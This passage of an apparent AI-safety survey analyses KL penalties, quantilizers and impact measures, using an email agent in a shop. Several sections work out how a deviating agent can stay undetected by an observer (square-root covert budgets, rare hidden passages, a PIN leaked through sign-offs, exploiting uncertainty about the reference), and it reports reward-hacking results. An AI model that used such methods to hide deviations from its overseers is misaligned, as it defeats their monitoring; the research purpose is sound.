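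For the 2% agent, the two rates are close. In the long run, misses fall by a factor of e for every 321 emails and false alarms by the same factor for every 256. The two rates differ greatly when one policy does something that the other never does.

An agent that stops offering refunds, which the reference offers in 1% of emails, has a KL(agent‖reference) of 0.010 nats per email, while KL(reference‖agent) is infinite. If the owner flags every record that contains no refunds, she will always catch this agent. She will also raise a false alarm if the reference happens to offer no refunds in n emails. The probability of that is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 emails.

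The agent described earlier is the opposite case. It sends a customer's address to a stranger once in a million emails, and the reference never does, so KL(agent‖reference) is infinite. One such email proves that the agent is acting rather than the reference, so the owner can avoid false alarms entirely by waiting for one before she raises an alarm. But after 1,000 emails, there is a 99.9% chance that she hasn't seen one.

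A KL penalty in its usual direction keeps the agent from producing conclusive evidence that it has deviated from the reference policy, but an owner who knows what the reference usually does can still notice when the agent stops doing it.

Lami extends the lemma to cases where each hypothesis is a set of distributions and the observations may depend on one another, as successive emails to the same customer do. Under conditions such as convexity of both sets, the error falls at a rate set by the smallest long-run divergence between a member of one set and a member of the other. The closest pair sets the rate because the observer's test has to work for every distribution in both sets.

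### How long an observer has to wait

The owner doesn't have to decide in advance how many emails to read. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, she updates the likelihood ratio after each email and stops when it reaches a threshold, such as 100 to 1 in favour of the agent over the reference policy. If the emails come from the reference policy, the chance that the ratio ever gets that high is at most 1 in 100, however many she reads.

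If the agent is acting, the log-likelihood ratio has to climb to ln 100, or 4.6 nats, at an average of 0.0039 nats per email. So

expected wait ≈ ln(threshold) / KL(agent‖reference) = 4.605 / 0.00391 ≈ 1,180 emails.

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) shows that any test that is certain to detect the agent eventually, and has a false-alarm probability of at most α, needs at least ln(1/α) / KL(agent‖reference) observations on average. Wald's test approaches this limit as α goes to zero. In the shop, it comes close at α = 0.01. The log-likelihood ratio can cross the threshold only on a refund and may overshoot it by up to 0.69 nats, so the average lies between 1,177 and 1,354 emails.

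The time needed to gather evidence grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so evidence of 10,000 to 1 takes only twice as long as evidence of 100 to 1. Small deviations take much longer to detect. In the earlier example with standard replies, vouchers and refunds, the penalised agent at β = 1 diverges by 0.33 nats per email, and the limit for 100-to-1 evidence is 14 emails. At β = 10, the limit is about 4,900 emails. Once β is large, doubling it makes the observer wait four times as long and halves the agent's gain in reward.

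### The square-root law

Suppose the agent has to keep its total divergence below a fixed number of nats, δ, however many emails it writes. With n emails, it can spend δ/n on each. Close to the reference, KL grows with the square of the deviation. Raising the refund rate from r to r + ε costs about

ε² / ( 2 · r · (1 − r) ) nats per email.

Setting this equal to δ/n gives

ε ≈ √( 2 · r · (1 − r) · δ / n ).

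The deviation per email, ε, must therefore shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of emails. The total number of extra refunds, n · ε, still grows, but only as √n. With a budget of 0.1 nats and a reference rate of 1%, the agent can add about 4.4 refunds over 10,000 emails, in which the reference would offer about 100. Over a million emails, it can add about 44 to the reference's 10,000.

These extra refunds are hard to spot because the reference policy's refund count varies by chance. The standard deviation of that count is about 10 refunds for 10,000 emails and about 100 for a million, so in both cases the agent adds a little under half a standard deviation.

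The same scaling applies to reward. A strongly penalised agent gains about V/β per email and diverges from the reference by V/(2β²) nats, where V is the variance of the reward under the reference. If the total divergence over n emails is limited to δ nats, β has to grow as √n, and the total gain is √(2Vδn). For the three kinds of reply, V is 0.166. Keeping the total divergence at 0.1 nats over 10,000 emails requires a β of about 91, and the agent then scores about 18 satisfaction points above the reference's 1,200.

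Bash and colleagues derived the square-root law for radio. A sender, Alice, wants to send Bob a message over a noisy channel without a listener, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Willie receives noise, which corresponds to the reference policy, plus a weak signal when Alice transmits. To keep Willie's error sum above any chosen level below 1, Alice has to reduce the signal's power in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times she uses the channel. If she shares a secret codebook with Bob and knows a lower limit on the noise Willie receives, she can then send a number of bits proportional to √n, so the number of hidden bits per use falls toward zero as n grows.

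Bash and colleagues also proved that if Alice's message grows faster than √n, either Willie detects it almost with certainty or Bob can't decode it reliably. In the proof, Willie only compares the average power he receives with a threshold, without knowing anything about Alice's code. An observer who knows the reference in detail can therefore enforce the square-root law while knowing almost nothing about the agent. They point out that a similar law governs steganography, the hiding of messages in images and other files, because it also depends on KL being quadratic near zero.

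Willie might know more than this, and real channels also carry public transmissions that could help hide a signal. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) gives him everything he could physically obtain, including the protocol, the timing and measurements of the channel. He subtracts the public signals as well as he can and tests what remains. The paper limits KL(transmitting‖silent) to a fixed budget δ, and penalties on an agent usually use the same direction of KL. Alice's power per use is then 2σ²·√(δ/n), where σ² is the variance of the noise left after the subtraction.

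The better-informed observer therefore changes the constant but not the square root. If he subtracts the public signals with an error as large as his receiver noise, Alice can send twice as many bits as she could if he subtracted them perfectly. Ahmadi and colleagues also show that she gains nothing by concentrating her signal in occasional bursts. When the noise is constant, spreading the power evenly is best, because the penalty is quadratic and one large deviation adds more to it than many small ones.

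The law can fail in two ways that matter for agents. First, the observer may not know the variance of the remaining noise. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the observer does, but they note that lasting uncertainty about it may let hidden messages grow in proportion to n. The shop's owner would face this kind of uncertainty if she knew only that clerks offer refunds in between 0.9% and 1.1% of emails. An agent could then raise the rate from 1.0% to 1.1% and keep it there indefinitely without her detecting it.

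The law also assumes that each deviation earns a reward only once. An agent can do better if its early choices affect everything that follows. If its first email moves a customer to a subscription that the clerks offer 1% of the time, that choice adds at most 4.6 nats to the relative entropy, and the agent collects the reward every month afterwards. The early switch in behaviour that Cohen and colleagues observed is an example.

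### Objectives that reward low observability

The penalised objective, which *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* writes with a default policy as the reference, has a second reading. If the default is whatever an observer expects to see, the objective becomes

expected task reward − weight · expected evidence that the observer gains.

A low-observability objective that penalizes KL divergence from the reference policy has the same optimal policy as KL-penalized training, an exponential tilt of the reference. Training an agent with a KL penalty therefore makes it harder to detect as a side effect. Research on agents that hide from supervisors or opponents, including *Deception in Supervisory Control* (2019) and *Identity Concealment Games* (2021), uses the same divergence to make agents harder to detect.

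The suitable reference depends on whether the purpose is safety or low observability. In safety work, Cohen and colleagues describe the constraint as a way to keep an agent near a familiar policy so that it avoids catastrophic ones. Developers choose the reference because they consider its behaviour acceptable, regardless of whether anyone is watching. For low observability, the right reference is what the observer expects, good or bad. If the owner wrongly believes that her clerks offer refunds in 5% of emails, an agent trying to escape her notice should aim for 5%, while a KL-penalised agent stays near the true rate of 1%. Some proposals go further and treat undetectability as a measure of how little an agent has changed the world.

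A KL penalty on a language model covers the probability of every token, including differences in wording that nobody will notice, while a low-observability objective covers only what the observer sees. If the observer is an accountant who sees only the shop's payments, the agent may write anything as long as the payments look normal. In related safety work, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that developers should compare occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that policies visit, rather than action probabilities alone, because occupancy measures also capture where the actions lead.

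A low-observability agent's incentives therefore change with the surveillance. When the accountant starts reading emails as well, its objective starts to depend on how emails are worded, while the KL-penalised agent's objective stays the same.

### Partial views

An observer who sees only part of the agent's record, or a summary of it, can't gain more evidence than one who sees all of it. This is the data-processing inequality. If f is any way of turning the full record into what the observer sees, including one that adds random noise, then

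KL( f(agent's record) ‖ f(reference's record) ) ≤ KL( agent's record ‖ reference's record ).

An observer with the full record could compute the partial view f and run any test that uses it, so the partial view can't support a better test than the full record does.

If emails are independent, the total number of refunds over 1,000 emails preserves all the evidence, because the order of the refunds carries none. A coarser summary can lose most of the evidence. Suppose the clerks answer 100 emails a day and the owner learns only whether there was at least one refund that day. The probability of a day with a refund is 63% under the reference and 87% under the agent. Each day then gives her 0.14 nats, about a third of the 0.39 nats in that day's emails.

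For a developer, the inequality means that a budget on the whole record of actions covers every observer who sees only that record or its consequences, such as customers or the accountant. Ahmadi and colleagues likewise limit everything the listener receives, which also limits what he can learn after subtracting the public signals. This limit is stricter than necessary, and it halves the number of hidden bits in their example where the subtraction error equals the receiver noise.

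The inequality doesn't cover information the observer gets from other sources. For example, an agent could offer refunds at exactly the clerks' rate but give them all to one person's friends. The refund count wouldn't reveal this, but someone who knows who the friends are could identify the agent quickly. A divergence calculated separately for each customer would capture the difference, while one calculated from the overall refund rate would not. Similarly, an observer who inspects a model's internal computations has evidence beyond its actions, so the bounds on its actions don't apply.

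### What real observers lack

The likelihood-ratio test requires the probability of each action under both policies. The lower bounds on error still hold for an observer who doesn't have these probabilities, since having less information can't reduce her error. But the figures for what an observer can achieve, such as the wait of 1,180 emails, are optimistic for her.

Uncertainty about the reference does more damage. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when the reference could be any member of a set, the formula for the wait uses the smallest divergence from the agent to a member of that set in place of the ordinary KL. Suppose the owner knows only that her clerks' refund rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%. She has to rule out 1.5% before she can accuse an agent whose rate is 2%, and the divergence between those rates is 0.00077 nats. The minimum expected wait rises from about 1,180 emails to about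 6,000. If the range extended to 2%, she could not detect the agent from any number of emails.

For many families of distributions, Agrawal and colleagues find tests that work against a whole range of possible agents and, as the allowed false-alarm rate approaches zero, reach the same limit on expected detection time as tests designed for a known agent. Not knowing the agent matters more when it is very close to the reference. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the expected detection time for some sequences of ever-closer agents grows at least as fast as (1/KL) · ln ln(1/KL), though the double logarithm grows extremely slowly. These results assume independent observations from a fixed distribution, and an agent that adapts to its customers may violate that assumption.

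Developers in practice allow divergences far above the range in which an agent would be undetectable. A developer would have to limit the total divergence to 0.02 nats to guarantee, through Pinsker's inequality, that any observer's false-alarm and miss rates sum to at least 0.9. The smaller of the budgets that Cohen and colleagues tried, 10 nats over 256 tokens, is 500 times larger. An agent that uses all 10 nats produces evidence that favours it over the reference by a geometric mean of about 22,000 to 1. When the evidence builds up steadily, as in the refund example, the best test's false-alarm and miss rates sum to 0.035.

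A divergence of 10 nats per episode doesn't ensure that an observer will catch the agent in any particular episode. Suppose an agent follows the reference policy in 99% of episodes and in the other 1% writes a specific long passage that the reference would produce with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Its divergence is 9.9 nats per episode, nearly all of it from the rare passage. An observer who sees one episode has a 1% chance of seeing the passage, which would be overwhelming evidence of deviation, and otherwise learns almost nothing.

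## The case for capping probability ratios: quantilizers

A KL budget limits the average log ratio between the agent's and the reference policy's action probabilities, whereas Taylor's quantilizer limits the ratio for every action. It ranks the reference policy's actions by score, keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. No action can therefore be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy, however high its score.

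### How a quantilizer chooses

If r(a) is the reference's probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability is

Q(a) = r(a)/q if a ranks above the cutoff, and Q(a) = 0 if it ranks below.

When the cutoff falls partway through an action's probability, that action gets whatever probability is left over.

In the example with three replies, refunds (1% of the clerks' replies) and vouchers (9%) have the highest rewards and together make up the top tenth. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore gives a refund 10% of the time and a voucher the other 90%. Its average reward is 1.2, against the clerks' 0.12. At q = 1 the agent imitates the clerks, and at q = 0.01 it always gives refunds. At q = 0.5 the top half includes some of the standard replies, so the agent sends the standard reply 80% of the time, a voucher 18% and a refund 2%.

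A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores. If the reward for a refund rose from 3 to 3,000, the 0.1-quantilizer would behave as before, while a KL-penalised agent at β = 1 would almost always give refunds.

### The guarantee

Suppose each action has some cost c(a) that the score leaves out. The designers don't know this cost, but it is never negative. Because Q(a) is at most r(a)/q,

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ r(a) · c(a).

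The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the reference policy's. If the clerks' emails do an average of 5 pence of unmeasured harm, a 0.1-quantilizer's emails do an average of at most 50 pence. MIRI's example is a system with the goal of curing cancer, which might lower cancer rates by making people die of something else first. If the reference policy almost never does this, a quantilizer will rarely do it, even if the plan scores highest.

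Any policy that offers this guarantee for every possible cost must cap its probability ratios at 1/q. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, that action might be the only harmful one, and the expected cost would then be more than 1/q times the reference policy's. The policy with the highest expected reward under this cap is the quantilizer, which raises the best action's probability to its limit, then the second-best action's, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

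Setting β to about 1.2 also holds a KL-penalised agent to a refund rate of 10%. This agent still sends the standard reply 73% of the time, and it earns 0.47 on average, compared with 1.2 for the quantilizer. But it diverges from the clerks by only 0.18 nats per email, compared with 2.30 for the quantilizer.

The figure of 2.30 is ln 10. When the cutoff falls between two actions, every action the quantilizer takes is exactly 1/q times as likely as under the reference. The log ratio is then the same for every action, so the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio, is ln(1/q). If the cutoff splits an action, the divergence is smaller. At q = 0.5 in the shop, for example, it is 0.044 nats, compared with 0.69 for ln 2.

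### A one-in-a-million disaster

Suppose the reference deletes the shop's order records one time in a million, and a faulty reward function gives deletion the highest reward. An agent with a KL budget of 1 nat can delete the records 9.5% of the time. The deletions contribute 0.095 · ln(95,000), or 1.09 nats, and the other actions subtract 0.09. With 10 nats, the agent can delete the records 76% of the time.

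A quantilizer with a divergence of 1 nat has a ratio cap of e, or about 2.7, so it deletes the records at most 0.0003% of the time. At 10 nats, the cap is about 22,000, and it deletes them at most 2.2% of the time.

A KL-penalised agent uses its full KL budget only if the reward for doing so is high enough. The probability of deletion reaches 9.5% only if deletion scores about 11.6β more than the alternatives. The penalty also limits the probability ratio to exp(D/β), where D is the range of rewards, but this limit is useful only to developers who know D. They can set a quantilizer's cap without knowing D, which is useful when they fear that some action has an absurdly high score by mistake.

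### The Rényi family

KL and the ratio cap belong to one family. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define the Rényi divergence of order α as

D_α(agent‖reference) = ( 1/(α − 1) ) · ln Σ p(a)^α · r(a)^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At order 2 it is a function of the chi-squared divergence, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. The divergence never decreases as the order rises, because higher orders give more weight to large ratios. It is the same at every order if the policy is the reference conditioned on some set of actions, as a quantilizer is when no action straddles its cutoff.

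In *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor proposed agents that maximise a score minus a multiple of one of these divergences. The best policy is the exponential tilt at order 1, a quantilizer at infinite order, and a compromise between the two at orders in between. The table shows how often an agent could delete the shop's records under each.

| Order | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 10 nats |
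|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 9.5% | 76% |
| 2 | 0.13% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 3.2% |
| Infinite (ratio cap) | 0.0003% | 2.2% |

Most of the protection arrives early. At a budget of 1 nat, going from order 1 to order 2 cuts the limit about 70-fold.

The same post raises an objection. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't do it the way the person does. A reference policy trained to imitate the person will fill in the grid plausibly but usually get it wrong. If it solves one puzzle in a million, a 0.001-quantilizer solves at most one in a thousand, because the cap on probability ratios limits rare successes as well as rare disasters. A KL-penalised agent can solve far more, but nothing ensures that it does so in a humanlike way.

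### Quantilizing by sampling

GreaterWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but developers can approximate one by drawing many actions from the reference, scoring them and picking at random from the top fraction q. This takes at least 1/q samples per decision, so each additional nat of divergence multiplies that minimum by e.

In best-of-n sampling, a common related method, the agent draws n actions from the reference policy and takes the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so it becomes at most n times as likely, which is the same guarantee a quantilizer gives with q = 1/n. In the shop, best-of-10 gives refunds 9.6% of the time, vouchers 56% and standard replies 35%, for an average reward of 0.84. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the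 divergence of best-of-n from the reference at every Rényi order. For n = 10, the bounds range from 1.40 nats at order 1 to 2.30 nats at infinite order.

The guarantee allows hidden harm to grow in proportion to n, and experiments with best-of-n suggest that this is a practical concern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that true reward first rises and then falls as selection becomes stronger, and that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of such methods. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) traces the problem to responses that are rare under the reference. When n is large, the sample includes some of these responses, and best-of-n picks those that the reward model overrates.

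*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same tendency in models that control robots. As n grew, the selected actions increasingly had over-optimistic scores. With 75 candidates and the better settings, spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates raised the rate of safe task completion by 8 or 9 percentage points over the unsteered model's 43.8%. Spreading it very widely lost most of that gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes lowering the scores of responses about which the reward model is uncertain.

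### Repeated decisions

The cap compounds when an agent quantilizes each decision separately. Over n emails, the agent can make a particular series (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. Suppose the clerks sign off with "Best wishes" or "Kind regards" equally often. A 0.5-quantilizer can double the probability of either, so it can choose every sign-off. The clerks would produce any given series of 20 sign-offs about one time in a million, but the agent can produce it with certainty. Twenty such choices are enough to pass a six-digit PIN to an accomplice, although no single email does any harm. MIRI reports that Taylor showed ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

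The compounding becomes dangerous when harm comes from a combination of actions, or when early actions change later situations. If the emails are separate cases and their harms add up, each email's expected harm rises by at most a factor of 1/q, and so does the total.

Designers can instead quantilize whole plans, so that the agent ranks complete series of emails and samples from the top fraction q. The guarantee then covers combinations of emails, but the agent can deviate very little per email. Over 1,000 emails, a 0.1-quantilizer diverges from the clerks by 2.3 nats in total, or an average of 0.0023 nats per email.

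Choosing the plan as a whole still achieves more than dividing the same cap among the emails. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) explains that, close to the reference, Rényi divergences of finite order grow with the square of the deviation, while the infinite-order divergence grows in direct proportion to it. Suppose the total cap is 0.1 nats over 10,000 emails, and the clerks would give about 100 refunds. If the agent divides the cap equally among the emails, it can add only a thousandth of a refund in total, in expectation. If it quantilizes over whole records, with q at 0.905, it excludes the records with the fewest refunds and adds about 1.9 refunds. A KL budget of the same size allowed it to add 4.4.

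### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, in work that GreaterWrong dates to April 2018, found a version of quantilization for long interactions that avoids some of this compounding. Her setting is a Markov decision process, where the effect of an action depends only on the current state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown, nonnegative penalty. All the designers know about the penalty is that it averages at most 1 under the reference policy. They want the policy with the highest guaranteed value of reward minus η times the penalty, where η sets how much the penalty matters.

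Kosoy proved that this "quantilal" policy maximises

expected reward − η · max over states of ( agent's occupancy / reference's occupancy ),

where a state's occupancy is the share of time a policy spends there, with later times usually counting for less.

In the proof, an adversary chooses the penalties and does the most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state whose occupancy the agent has raised by the largest factor. If clerks leave a customer's account frozen 1% of the time, the penalty for a frozen account can be as high as 100 without pushing the clerks' average above 1. An agent that leaves accounts frozen 5% of the time then incurs an average penalty of 5, which is the ratio of the two occupancies.

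If the weight on later times shrinks by a constant factor per step, the quantilal policy needs to depend only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomise. When the rewards and the environment's dynamics are known, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, so this kind of quantilization is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

The result limits how often the agent reaches a state, whatever series of actions leads there. It assumes harm adds up over states. In the sign-off example, the protection would work only if the state included the record of past emails. If it included only the latest email, the agent could still send the PIN.

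### When the guarantee is the best available

The guarantee requires that unmeasured effects can only be harmful. Carey (2019) worked out what happens without that assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* He writes an action's true utility as the proxy reward plus a hidden reward. The designers know that the hidden reward averages at least −k over the reference's actions, because good demonstrators rarely do what they want to prevent, even though they may leave things out of their instructions. He asks which policy has the best worst case.

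If the hidden reward is never positive, some quantilizer has the highest guaranteed utility, which is its average proxy reward minus k/q. Suppose that hidden harm in the clerks' emails averages at most k = 0.05 points. The 0.1-quantilizer is then guaranteed 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 points, compared with 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07 for imitation and 3 − 5 = −2 for always giving refunds. The best choice of q depends heavily on k, which the designers have to estimate because their score, by definition, doesn't measure hidden harm. If k is below 0.02, always giving refunds has the best guarantee, and if k is above 0.12, imitation does.

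If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c · (1 − q)/q. With c at 0.1, the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee drops from 0.7 to −0.2, which is worse than imitation's. This happens because small benefits in the clerks' common replies could be masking serious harm in the rare ones, and the quantilizer gives up the common replies.

Carey shows that if hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit does not, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee. For example, if no email can do more than 2 points of hidden harm, always giving refunds guarantees 1 point, and no quantilizer between the two extremes can guarantee more than the better of them. If neither harm nor benefit has a limit, only imitation guarantees anything. In the clerks' record, an enormous benefit from one action could be offsetting an enormous harm from another, and any change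 in how often each action is taken might upset the balance. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses Taylor identified, as a problem that arises when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey's case for quantilizing is therefore strongest for limited tasks, where a score can overstate how well things went but is unlikely to miss a large benefit.

### Tests in simple environments

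*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tested a quantilizer in a small grid world. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the others gave 0.1. The quantilizer explored the grid, picked at random among the tiles whose observed reward exceeded a threshold, and stayed there. The paper compared it with Q-learning, a standard way of learning which actions earn the most reward, and with a softmax version that chooses better-rated actions more often but not always. The table gives average true rewards after a million steps.

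| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. The quantilizer did much better on average, but its results varied widely because it also settled there in some runs.

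Everitt and colleagues proved that a well-chosen threshold can keep this kind of agent's average loss below about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound holds if high-reward states are common, the agent can stay in any state it chooses, and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt. Under the same conditions, ordinary reward maximisers can have an average loss close to 1.

The comparison with softmax reflects the choice of reference as much as the cap. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a single corrupt state. Softmax spreads its choices over actions, so it nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. The quantilizer chooses evenly between the two states, so it avoids the corrupt one half the time. A quantilizer that sampled evenly from the actions would fail as softmax does. Everitt and colleagues recognise the same problem with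 sampling whole policies, since many policies may collect their reward from one corrupt state. They propose grouping policies by the states that reward them, but consider this computationally impractical.

Carey tried quantilizers on three harder tasks, using recordings of people playing. He trained networks to imitate the top-scoring fraction q of the recordings.

- In Mountain Car, the player has to drive a car out of a valley quickly, but the proxy reward was the car's position to the right. The optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
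- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel far without falling, but the proxy reward was how far it leaned forward. The optimiser leaned and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true utility subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimiser trapped it.

The quantilizers had higher true utility than the optimisers on all three tasks. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation, but quantilizers with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract is more favourable than these results, since it reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

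Video Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, because its hidden penalty could only lower the score. Hopper was the clearest success despite having no guarantee. Part of this mismatch between theory and results may have arisen because the networks only roughly reproduced the selected recordings and had few to learn from. At q = 0.01, about 38 recordings remained for Hopper, 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for Video Pinball.

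### Useful actions and dangerous ones

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post from 2022, Adam Jermyn argues that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. His reference is a language model that imitates what a good person would do. Such a model is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, and lowering q makes both more likely. A lower q also brings in samples further from ordinary human behaviour, and Jermyn worries that some might imitate a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant scientist.

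The strength of this objection depends on the probability s that the reference succeeds at a task and the probability d that it causes a disaster. To succeed reliably, a quantilizer needs a q of about s, and it may then cause a disaster with probability up to d/s. If the reference succeeds once in a thousand attempts and causes a disaster once in a million, the limit is 0.1%. If it also succeeds only once in a million, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Quantilizing is therefore useful for tasks where the reference sometimes succeeds and its failures are harmless. A reply to Jermyn's post makes a similar point and adds that an unsafe reference is the more serious problem.

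*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. But designers need to know that the reference policy rarely causes harm. If the clerks deleted records once in a thousand emails, a 0.01-quantilizer could delete them 10% of the time. To be 95% confident that the clerks' rate is below one in a million, designers would need about three million emails with no deletions. *Embedded Agency* also warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

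Much the same applies to seizing resources. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses whether various decision rules, including quantilization, tend to seek power. A ratio cap discourages power-seeking only to the extent that the reference policy rarely seeks power.

A quantilizer could also get around the cap by building a maximiser to carry out the task without any limit. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will seldom hand its decisions to a maximiser if the reference hardly ever does so. *Embedded Agency* replies, in effect, that this is accidental, because a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds successors.

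### What one observation can reveal

A ratio cap directly limits the evidence in any single observation. A 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times as likely as the clerks to send any given email, however suspicious the email looks. If the shop's owner starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the agent is acting, one email can raise them to no more than 1 to 100. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the data-processing inequality holds at every Rényi order, so the same cap applies to any summary of the email.

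The cost guarantee also covers alarms if a raised alarm counts as a cost of 1 and no alarm as a cost of 0. The agent then sets off the alarm at most 1/q times as often as the reference does. If the owner accepts false alarms on 1% of the clerks' emails, she catches a 0.1-quantilizer on at most 10% of its emails. The same bound means that her false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least q.

When the cap covers a whole record, these limits hold however long the record is. With q at 0.9, the two error rates sum to at least 0.9. The quantilizer's divergence can then be as high as 0.105 nats, about five times the 0.02 nats at which Pinsker's inequality gives the same guarantee. A ratio cap also prevents an agent from hiding an extremely improbable passage in 1% of its episodes, because the passage can become at most 1/q times as likely as under the reference.

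When the cap applies to each email separately, evidence accumulates quickly. A 0.1-quantilizer never sends the standard reply, which the clerks send 90% of the time, so each of its emails is 10 times as likely under the agent as under the clerks. Two emails give the owner odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the agent. The KL-penalised agent that gives refunds equally often still sends mostly standard replies, so the owner would need about 25 of its emails to gather the same evidence.

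## The case for penalising changes in the world: impact measures

A KL penalty and a ratio cap both compare the probabilities of actions, regardless of their consequences. If the shop's agent writes its emails in verse, which the clerks never do, its divergence is very large, even though customers' orders and accounts are unaffected. The case for impact measures is that designers worry about damage to the world rather than unfamiliar behaviour.

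An impact measure compares the state of the world with a baseline, such as what would have happened without the agent. It doesn't require a record of good behaviour to imitate, and it doesn't tie the agent to the reference policy's level of skill. An AI that solves Sudoku puzzles by a method no person would use incurs little penalty, because solving a puzzle changes very little in the world. The main difficulty is defining what counts as a small change.

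### Worlds with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider a very powerful AI with a simple goal, such as filtering spam from one email account. Shutting down the internet would achieve this goal. Instead of listing everything the AI must not do, they give it the utility

U = u − μ · R,

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no amount of success can justify an unlimited impact.

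The baseline is a world in which the AI never started. Armstrong and Levinstein define it by making the start depend on a signal that has to cross a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas. The signal nearly always gets through (X), but very rarely the gas blocks it and the AI stays off (¬X). R measures how much the probabilities of future events given X differ from their probabilities given ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a closed room, so that the sight of it running doesn't change the world.

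One weakness of this baseline is that people will probably try again if the AI fails to start, as Armstrong and Levinstein note. The world without the AI then becomes a world with the same AI slightly later. If the AI would do the same damage in both worlds, its measured impact is small.

Comparing the two worlds atom by atom would be useless, since any machine moves particles around and chaotic processes such as the weather magnify the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently and changes the result. They don't want to count this as a high impact, because many other small events could have swung the same election, so they compare what someone could predict in advance rather than what happens.

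Their first measure describes each possible world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values count as the same world. If V is a complete set of values, then

R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |.

The quantities an impact measure tracks needn't matter in themselves. An AI could hardly take control of much of the world without disturbing some of them, and each extra quantity makes this harder to avoid. Designers have to leave out anything that directly shows whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use.

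Taking the maximum can make R tiny even when the AI's effect is easy to detect, because with billions of quantities, every complete set of values is extremely improbable, with or without the AI. Suppose a million sets were equally likely without the AI, and the AI replaced them with a million different, equally likely ones. R would be one in a million, although anyone could tell the two kinds of world apart with certainty. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences, would be 1. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work, which leaves room for a measure like this one.

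They rule out KL divergence for comparing the two worlds directly because X is certain in one and impossible in the other, which makes the divergence infinite however little the AI does. The divergence can be finite if designers compare only quantities that don't reveal X.

### Undetectability as low impact

Under the heading "Undetectable means unimpactful?", Armstrong and Levinstein treat impact as a detection problem. They imagine somebody who may have lived in nineteenth-century London. If we can't tell from all the evidence available today whether this person existed, they probably had very little impact.

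For an AI, the evidence is everything in a slice of the future, such as the state of the world 50 years later. The examiner is an idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power. The AI can't carry out the examiner's calculations, but it can estimate what the examiner would conclude and choose its actions accordingly. Ideally, each event g in the slice would be equally likely with and without the AI, so that

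R = expected value of | P(g | X) − P(g | ¬X) | = 0.

But an examiner with unlimited powers and complete data might always find some trace of an AI, even one that did almost nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose a graded version, in which the examiner receives a growing random sample of the data. R is the smallest share of the data at which the expected likelihood ratio, in favour of either X or ¬X, exceeds 10, a threshold they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

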